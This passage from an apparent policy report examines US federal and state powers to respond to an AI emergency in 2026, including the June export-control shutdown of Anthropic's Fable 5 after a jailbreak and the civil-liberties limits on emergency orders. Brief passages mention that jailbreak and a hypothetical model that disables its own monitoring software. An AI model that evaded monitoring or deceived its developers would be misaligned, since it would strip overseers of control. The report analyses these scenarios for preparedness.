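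The memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. An accident at a careful company could kill people without anyone committing a crime, and prosecutors could do little to help while it was happening.

### What Congress has required

The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence (systems that match people at most intellectual work). The committee must also consider how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. Because the committee focuses on the military, it is unlikely to produce a plan for a civilian emergency.

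Congress had not finished the 2027 act by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on selling AI chips to China. Such limits might slow China's progress but would do little to prepare Americans for an emergency at home.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so from January 2027 the SIF will report to a President whose opponents control Congress. House leaders have considered a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, much as committees did after Congress created DHS. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to look into the causes of AI failures as they happen and inform Congress, but a caucus is an informal group of members and cannot issue subpoenas.

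### What the states require

State governments already require reporting that the federal government only requests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

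Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, before any public release. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the worried employees in Wasil and colleagues' scenario would at least have an office to contact. The state may pass reports to the federal government. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the Act does not let the emergency office shut down a model.

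New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Illinois has added a law on auditing AI developers.

The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, directed the Justice Department to form a group to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. However, an executive order cannot overturn a state law. That takes a court ruling or an Act of Congress that overrides state law, which is called preemption. Congress has so far refused to pass such an act, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99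 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a spending bill.

Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules and that national security is a federal matter. An incident at a company in San Francisco could harm people in every state, and a state emergency office is a strange place for the country's first official warning to arrive. But there is no equivalent federal reporting duty to replace California's. If a court struck down the state's law, the main effect on preparedness would be that fewer officials heard about incidents.

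The Justice Department's new task force has taken over the cases and staff of the group that challenges state laws. The SIF's main contact in the department is therefore also responsible for trying to overturn some of the country's only mandatory incident-reporting requirements. Meanwhile, the SIF is building a federal system to collect similar reports.

In the table, each function from the opening section appears with the bodies that hold it for AI in December 2026.

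| Function | Who holds it for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assess threats | NSA for hacking ability; CAISI through voluntary agreements; Director of National Intelligence for foreign AI; SIF for a single report | No agency has to assess every kind of catastrophic AI risk |
| Write plans | National security agencies for their own systems; SIF recommends readiness measures | The June documents do not assign anyone a national plan for an AI emergency |
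| Control budgets | Each department, the White House budget office and Congress | No official reviews AI preparedness spending as a whole |
| Direct agencies | The President; CISA for the defence of civilian networks; department heads for their own staff | The SIF has no known power to command agencies |
| Order private parties | FTC, Justice and Commerce under general laws, including export controls; states under their AI laws | The June order creates no power to make a developer submit to tests or stop a model |

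## What could the government order in an AI emergency?

No federal law plainly lets an official order an American company to switch off an AI model, or stop training one, because it is dangerous. In an emergency, officials would have to use powers that Congress created for wars, sanctions, shortages and epidemics. The Commerce Department has done this once, in June 2026, when it applied export controls, which normally govern trade, to Anthropic's two newest models. The company took both offline within hours.

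### The existing powers

These are the main federal powers that officials might try to use.

| Power | Who may use it, and when | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The President, by declaring a national emergency, which the act does not define | Nothing by itself; it unlocks powers in other laws |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The President, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad | Blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest |
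| Defense Production Act | The President and departments acting for him, when national defence requires it; no declaration needed | Putting government orders first, allocating materials and facilities, demanding information |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President, after proclaiming an emergency (for radio) or a state or threat of war (for wired networks) | Closing or taking over communication facilities |
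| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Secretary, in wartime or an electricity emergency | Temporary orders on generating and delivering power |
| Stafford Act | The President, usually at a governor's request | Federal money, supplies and staff for states |
| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | Federal health officials, to stop disease entering the country or crossing state lines | Quarantine, inspection, disinfection |
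| 10 U.S.C. 282 | The Defense Secretary, at the Attorney General's request, when both find a WMD emergency | Military specialists and equipment to help the Justice Department |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department; no emergency needed | Requiring a licence before technology goes abroad or to a foreigner |

The President can use some powers only after declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He must name the other laws he intends to use, and can choose from more than a hundred. On 26 August 2026, for example, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage power grid and invoked IEEPA. The Energy Department can now ban purchases of such equipment and require owners to isolate or remove some that they have already installed, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*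 (2026). This could affect a data centre that depends on the equipment, regardless of what its computers are doing, but only if the department has linked the equipment to a foreign entity that the order covers.

IEEPA is the broadest of the economic powers, and its main limit is that it requires a foreign connection. The President could probably use it to stop a foreign government from renting an American data centre or buying a stolen model. An accident at an American company is harder to cover because the threat must come substantially from abroad. Government lawyers might point to the company's foreign investors, but that would show only a foreign interest in the property, which is a separate requirement. IEEPA also bars restrictions on "informational materials", which may protect an open-weight model.

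In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not let a President impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly before a President can claim a power of great economic importance, and the other three relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. A President can still use the act to block transactions, but would now find it harder to argue that a general word in an old emergency law covers AI.

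The Defense Production Act looks more promising because it applies to domestic companies and does not require a foreign threat. Congress passed it in 1950 to supply the Korean War and must periodically renew most of it. Presidents have since used it for pandemic supplies and baby formula. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI companies to share safety test results, but President Trump repealed that order. Officials could use the act to buy computing time from a data centre ahead of other customers, but not to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

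In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to gain wider use of Anthropic's models, nearly the opposite of an emergency stop. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government had never used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that no American business had received this label before. Anthropic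 challenged the label in court. The label can cost a developer a great deal of money, but it does not prevent the developer from running a model.

Two other powers apply to the communication wires and power lines that serve a data centre. One, Section 706 of the Communications Act, lets the President close a "facility" for wired communication, and a data centre connected to the internet arguably qualifies. The President must first proclaim a state or threat of war. Disconnecting the data centre might keep an AI system from copying itself elsewhere, but it would not stop the computers inside.

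The government usually issues emergency orders about electricity under the Federal Power Act. In October 2026 it authorised a power distributor to move large customers onto back-up supplies if necessary to prevent blackouts. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, thought the measure could affect data centres. Officials would struggle to use such an order to stop AI training, because it requires a problem with the electricity supply and a data centre can keep training a model on its own generators.

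The next three powers in the table deal mainly with the consequences of an AI disaster. The Stafford Act would bring money and staff to a state whose hospitals had lost power, but it gives FEMA no authority over the company responsible. If an AI model had helped someone release a pathogen, health officials could quarantine people exposed to certain listed diseases, but they could not plausibly quarantine the model. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use the same power to halt evictions, and read it as covering measures that act directly on disease. Soldiers could help disable a chemical weapon under 10 U.S.C. 282, but an AI model that had helped design it would not count as a weapon of mass destruction.

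The courts have also grown warier of domestic troop deployments. In December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court declined to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued. That case concerned a different law, but the ruling makes it riskier for a President to count on troops to enforce an order against a company.

### The June 2026 export controls

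On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, then found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify flaws in software. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

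Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

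The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not mention American users. But under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut everyone out. Lutnick may have intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the company could no longer keep the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post copied on Backlist.

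#### The dispute over the facts

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. David Sacks, the former AI czar, said publicly that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted.

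Most of this technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing business, or from someone it consulted. The government published no evaluation of its own that outsiders could check these claims against. The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China.

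#### The dispute over the law

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but that it had never sent one this broad.

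The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation about technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It reasonably supports concern about a hacking tool, but it does not obviously support a restriction on every foreigner. The second is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This power requires consultation and public notice, and four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did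 not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The most important disagreement is over whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it.

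Commerce could reply that access may eventually give away the technology. Foreign companies can ask a model an enormous number of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable form of an ordinary program, even though people can reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested another argument, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters did not work.

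Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned.

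#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

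The episode gives some support to officials who want a power they can use quickly. The government stopped public access to a model in an afternoon and got a fix within three weeks. But the letter worked only because Anthropic did not know who its users were. A company that checked nationalities could have kept serving Americans, including any American criminals who had learned the jailbreak. The restriction on foreigners also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Other models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests stayed online. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials used the wrong instrument for a safety intervention because no other was immediately available.

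The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. Kessler later told Congress that developers who ignored the voluntary testing scheme knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Cooperation is still legally voluntary, but that threat gives companies a strong reason to do what officials ask. Without published criteria, they must also guess what would prompt another letter. Amodei himself favours giving the government the power to block dangerous models, under a law with clear standards and protection against political favouritism.

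### Stopping a training run in six hours

The June letter restricted access to finished models. Stopping a company from training one is harder.

Suppose an American company is training a new model in its own data centre in Texas. At noon an employee shows the NSA records in which the model appears to have disabled software that monitors it. NSA analysts fear that the model could break into other networks by evening. The company's managers think the cause is an ordinary software fault. The model has no customers, and no foreign government is involved. Officials want the training run stopped by six o'clock.

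**Asking the company.** Officials need no legal authority to ask for a pause, and asking would probably be the quickest method. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a pause of a few days need not destroy much work. But the company might refuse, as Anthropic initially did in June.

**An export control letter.** Commerce could have a letter ready in time, since in June it issued one less than four and a half hours after the first demand that Anthropic describes. But the letter's reach would be limited because the company is not sending the model anywhere. It could lawfully keep foreign employees away from the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest use of export controls on AI. That might disrupt the work if many of the engineers are foreign, but the Americans could carry on. To order them to stop, Commerce would need an even bolder legal theory than the one it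 used in June.

The President could declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) within the hour. But with no sign of foreign involvement, most lawyers would expect a court to reject an order based on the Act, especially after the tariff ruling.

The **Defense Production Act** would give lawyers the most to argue about. Its regulations allow Commerce to issue a directive that makes a company "take or refrain from taking" certain actions, and the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Read broadly, that would cover an order to stop. The counter-argument is that the directive is meant for allocating scarce supplies, and nothing is scarce in this case. The government could instead place a priority order for all the data centre's computing time, leaving none for training. But Commerce's rules give a company at least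 six hours to accept or reject even an urgent order, or twelve if the hazard has not yet happened, so the deadline would pass before the company had to reply.

The government would find it hard to use section 706 to cut the cables or the Federal Power Act to cut the power, because a suspected fault in Texas is neither a threat of war nor an electricity emergency.

**Going to a judge.** FBI agents can get a warrant within hours if they show probable cause that the servers contain evidence of a crime, and seizing the servers would end the run. But disabling the company's own monitoring software is not obviously a crime, especially when nobody intended it. The Justice Department could ask for a temporary restraining order, but it would have to tell the judge which law the company was breaking.

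**The governor.** Many states allow a governor who has declared a disaster to take control of private property. If Texas officials agreed that the danger qualified as a disaster, the governor might have a stronger legal basis for closing the building than any federal official. The governor would probably depend on the NSA for evidence, some of which might be too secret to share.

The President might also claim the power to act without a statute. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

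At six o'clock, the run would most likely stop only if the company had agreed to it. Even a legally doubtful order could help persuade the company to agree. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter but obeyed it the same evening, because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and a lawsuit would have taken much longer. A company that was convinced its model was safe and had lawyers ready might instead ask a judge to suspend the order.

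The government's legal position would be stronger under different facts. If a foreign intelligence service were stealing the weights, IEEPA would apply much more clearly. Evidence that the model had already broken into a hospital's network would give the FBI a good case for a warrant. But no order to the company would reach any earlier version it had already published. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant to give officials a more direct power to order a shutdown.

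## What protects civil liberties in an emergency?

An emergency order can rest on a valid statute and still violate the Constitution. Suppose someone uses an AI model to help release a dangerous microbe in Chicago. Health officials quarantine a neighbourhood, which takes away its residents' freedom of movement. Federal agents seize the developer's servers, which are private property. The FBI demands the names of everyone who asked the model about microbes, so students and doctors who did nothing wrong lose some privacy. The government orders researchers not to publish how the attacker got around the model's safeguards, which restricts their speech. The developer also loses its main product in one evening without a hearing, which raises a question of due process, the right to fair procedure when the government takes away liberty or property.

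American courts have ruled on measures of each kind, mostly in wars and epidemics. They have protected people unevenly, and often late.

### What the courts have allowed

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on presidential orders to companies. Hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a strike would leave troops in Korea short of weapons. Congress had decided against giving Presidents this power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman within eight weeks. Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A President's power to order a company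 to stop training an AI model would probably be uncertain, since Congress has neither granted nor clearly refused it.

The Constitution also limits what Congress can authorise in an emergency. During the Civil War, the Army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, for allegedly plotting to free Confederate prisoners, and a military commission sentenced him to hang. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to try a civilian in a state where the ordinary courts were open. Five of the nine justices added that Congress could not have given it that power. By then the war had been over for a year and Milligan had spent about 18 months in custody.

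*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the courts' most notorious failure. In 1942 the Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, refused to leave, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3. It said judges must be highly suspicious of racial restrictions, but accepted the Army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the Army's evidence. Researchers found the reports decades later, and in 1983 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel threw out the conviction. The Supreme Court called its 1944 decision wrong in 2018, while deferring to President Trump's restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries.

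Health officials have usually had more freedom. Cambridge, Massachusetts, required adults to be vaccinated against smallpox during an outbreak in 1902, and Henning Jacobson, a pastor, was fined $5 for refusing. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Court upheld the rule because it was a reasonable way to protect the public. It held that judges should step in only if a measure had no real connection to public health or plainly invaded a fundamental right. A federal court had already ruled against such a measure in 1900, when San Francisco quarantined Chinatown because of plague but drew the boundary to leave out buildings that white people occupied. The court ended the quarantine because it was discriminatory and because confining so many people together could spread the disease.

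The Supreme Court changed its approach to health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020 it voted 5–4 to leave California's limits on church attendance in place, and Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* to argue that officials needed room to act under uncertainty. That November, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, it voted 5–4 to block New York's limits of 10 and 25 worshippers in the worst-affected areas. Shops the state considered essential had no such limit in the strictest zones. Officials knew more about the virus by then, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett had also replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and her vote decided the case. In 2021 the Court settled on a rule that a state must meet the strictest constitutional test if it treats any comparable secular activity more leniently than worship. This rule would not help an AI company that had to shut down its model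 while competitors' equally capable models stayed online, because businesses have a much weaker right to equal treatment than worshippers do.

A company would do better to challenge the procedure. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago's health inspectors did not need to hold a hearing before destroying poultry they considered rotten, because the cold storage company could sue afterwards if they were wrong. Courts now weigh what the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much delay would harm the public. They would probably allow an order to switch off a model for a few days if a hearing followed promptly. An order to delete the model's weights would be much harder to justify if officials could store them securely instead.

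The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. But courts have made exceptions when officials destroy property, such as a house in the path of a fire, to stop an immediate danger. A developer therefore could not count on compensation.

Companies sometimes win early in court. Hoodline's *Trump Fast-Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026) relayed a CBS News report that a federal judge had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic.

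### Inspecting a company

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975 Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, refused to let a federal safety inspector past the front counter without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with him in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but made the warrant easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing that a neutral plan selected the company for inspection, even without evidence that the company has broken a rule.

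Inspectors can enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, provided that the statute limits when, where and what they may search. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. It counted only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It ruled that a hotel must have a chance to object to a neutral official before it faces a penalty for refusing. AI development is not one of the four, and a few reporting duties would probably not add it to the list. A federal inspector at an AI company would therefore normally need consent or a warrant.

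The United States faced the same difficulty with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, provides for routine international inspections of chemical plants that a country has declared, and for challenge inspections of any site that another member suspects. The treaty lets a country take its own constitutional rules on searches into account, and Congress used this allowance in a 1998 law. Under that law, officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a judge can issue an administrative warrant after checking that the treaty covers the plant and that the plant was not selected arbitrarily. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, which in turn requires probable cause. A company whose trade secrets leak because of an inspection can seek compensation from the federal government.

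This model could work for data centres. Developers could declare their largest ones, and inspectors could visit them under a neutral plan. Inspecting a suspicious undeclared site would be harder, because a rumour or a foreign government's accusation may not amount to probable cause. The 1998 law also lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and arms control specialists objected that other countries could copy this exception. The United States would face the same objection if it asked foreign governments to open their data centres to inspectors.

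The warrant requirement need not delay the response to a real emergency. Officers may enter a building without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside faces imminent serious harm or that evidence is about to disappear. Courts have mostly applied this exception to fires, violence and fleeing suspects. They would have to decide whether a company's own computer logs were enough to justify entry in a situation like the Texas case.

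Records about a company's users need separate protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the FBI should have had a warrant to get 127 days of a suspect's location records from telephone companies. Before that, the Court had held for decades that people lose most of their privacy in information they give to a business. People tell AI models about their illnesses and marriages, so there is a strong argument for requiring a warrant to read those conversations. Monitoring how much computing a customer rents reveals much less about anyone's private life, so a court would probably accept it more readily.

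### Stopping publication

Courts presume that prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government warned of grave harm.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the bomb's basic design from unclassified sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to seek an injunction against revealing nuclear weapons data even when the writer never saw a classified document. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, reasoning that the risk of contributing to nuclear war outweighed the harm of wrongly limiting freedom of the press. In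 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

Officials who wanted to suppress dangerous AI research could cite Judge Warren's reasoning about irreversible harm in *United States v. Progressive*, but the rest of the case would help them less. No higher court reviewed the injunction, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. The ban also failed, because other people could work out the same facts. A ban is easier to justify when only one laboratory knows something, but even then it might delay the spread of that knowledge by no more than a few months.

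The closest precedents for AI models themselves are about encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court reached a similar view in 2000, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor, but added that the government may regulate what code does more easily than what it expresses. A third appeals court applied that distinction in 2001 when it upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

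A paper explaining how to train a model would therefore have strong protection. Protection for a model's weights is less certain because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. A court could well decide that publishing weights is partly speech and still uphold a narrow restriction on an especially dangerous model.

### The watchdogs in 2026

People rarely sue over surveillance they do not know about, so some protection has to come from officials who can read secret files. The main body that does this is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's counterterrorism work. Its five members come from both parties, need Senate confirmation and serve staggered six-year terms. According to midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), the Trump administration emailed members in January 2025 asking them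 to resign, then dismissed them without stating a cause. This left one Republican member, too few for the board to make official decisions.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, won in a trial court that May. The D.C. Circuit suspended that judgment on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* reports that the judges held that only explicit words in a statute can protect such officials from dismissal, and the board's statute has none. The appeal then waited for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court's ruling ended removal protections for independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026).

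The privacy board's case returned to the appeals court in November 2026, alongside a dispute over a second board (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The dismissed members' lawyer argued that Congress wanted the board to be independent, because it had moved the board out of the President's executive office and deleted the clause in the original 2004 law that said members served at the President's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The history supports the lawyer's reading, but an implied protection is unlikely to hold if even written ones no longer do.

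The board's staff have continued to work, and in spring 2026 they published a report on section 702, a surveillance law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The FBI's searches of those messages for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 percent of searches complied with the newest rules. Outsiders could not have produced these figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post that favoured renewing the law, noted that the staff also worried about agents avoiding searches they should make. But the board's remit is counterterrorism, so even at full strength it might have no authority over emergency surveillance after an AI accident.

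Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within and can demand their records, have a wider remit but are vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector general who criticises an emergency programme now has good reason to fear being fired.

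Inspectors general also depend on employees who report wrongdoing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposal to require inspectors general to give security guidance within seven days to any intelligence employee who plans to contact Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, welcomed this but wanted further protections, and the committee rejected his amendment by nine votes to eight. He warned that some employees fear retaliation if the heads of their agencies learn the details of their complaints.

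The June memorandum on AI in national security forbids agencies to use AI to "censor free speech" or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", as Hoodline quotes it. The surveillance prohibition adds little to existing law, and its value depends on whether anyone independent checks what the agencies do.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

Jay Clayton is both Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which raises a related concern. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the second job gives him a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy. Intelligence agencies work in secret, and the rules for spying on foreigners are much looser than those for searching Americans. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that the CIA and NSA had spied on Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam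 War, even though the 1947 law that created the CIA had denied it police powers and any role in internal security.

Section 308 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would place a similar limit on the director, who would have no "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to three on 20 May 2026, more than four months before the President announced the SIF, so it was not reacting to Clayton's new role. Five Republicans, including the chairman, Tom Cotton, complained that intelligence offices had studied purely domestic terrorism under President Biden. Wyden, who voted against the bill, complained that the National Counterterrorism Center was moving into domestic law enforcement under President Trump. Each side mostly fears what the other side's President will do, which is a good reason to put the limits in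 law.

Section 308 would not stop Clayton from chairing the SIF, which has no known power to issue subpoenas. It also might not stop other members from passing him what they collect. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies, and its chairman is one of Clayton's deputies on the force. A rule on what intelligence agencies may receive, keep and use would address this risk more directly.

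Another part of the bill would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. This would protect Americans, but it could leave Clayton's analysts unsure whether they may examine an accident at an American AI company. The committee's report makes an exception so that counterterrorism analysts can respond to a terrorist attack of unknown origin. A malfunctioning AI system is not a terrorist attack, so Congress would need to add a time-limited exception for it.

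There is a reasonable case for giving the SIF to the intelligence director, who sees secret reports from many agencies about foreign attempts to steal or misuse AI. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, also reports that Clayton has had a mostly good reception in Washington and that his task force is concentrating on existing law. But a President can change the director quickly. In June 2026 the acting director was Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background whom the President had installed without a Senate vote, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, a critical commentary in The Bulwark. WNYC's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence* reported that Democrats feared Pulte would use intelligence against the President's rivals.

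According to N1, the SIF must report on the threats that AI technology poses to civil liberties. Its charter also makes the government responsible for enforcing the law to protect the country's founding principles. Examining the government's own emergency powers would make the report more useful, but N1 mentions no such requirement.

### Should judges defer to the President?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should mostly defer to the executive during an emergency. They contend that security and liberty often conflict, and that the executive is better placed to choose between them because it has more information and can act quickly and in secret. They doubt that fear makes officials much less rational, or that governments keep emergency powers permanently after a crisis.

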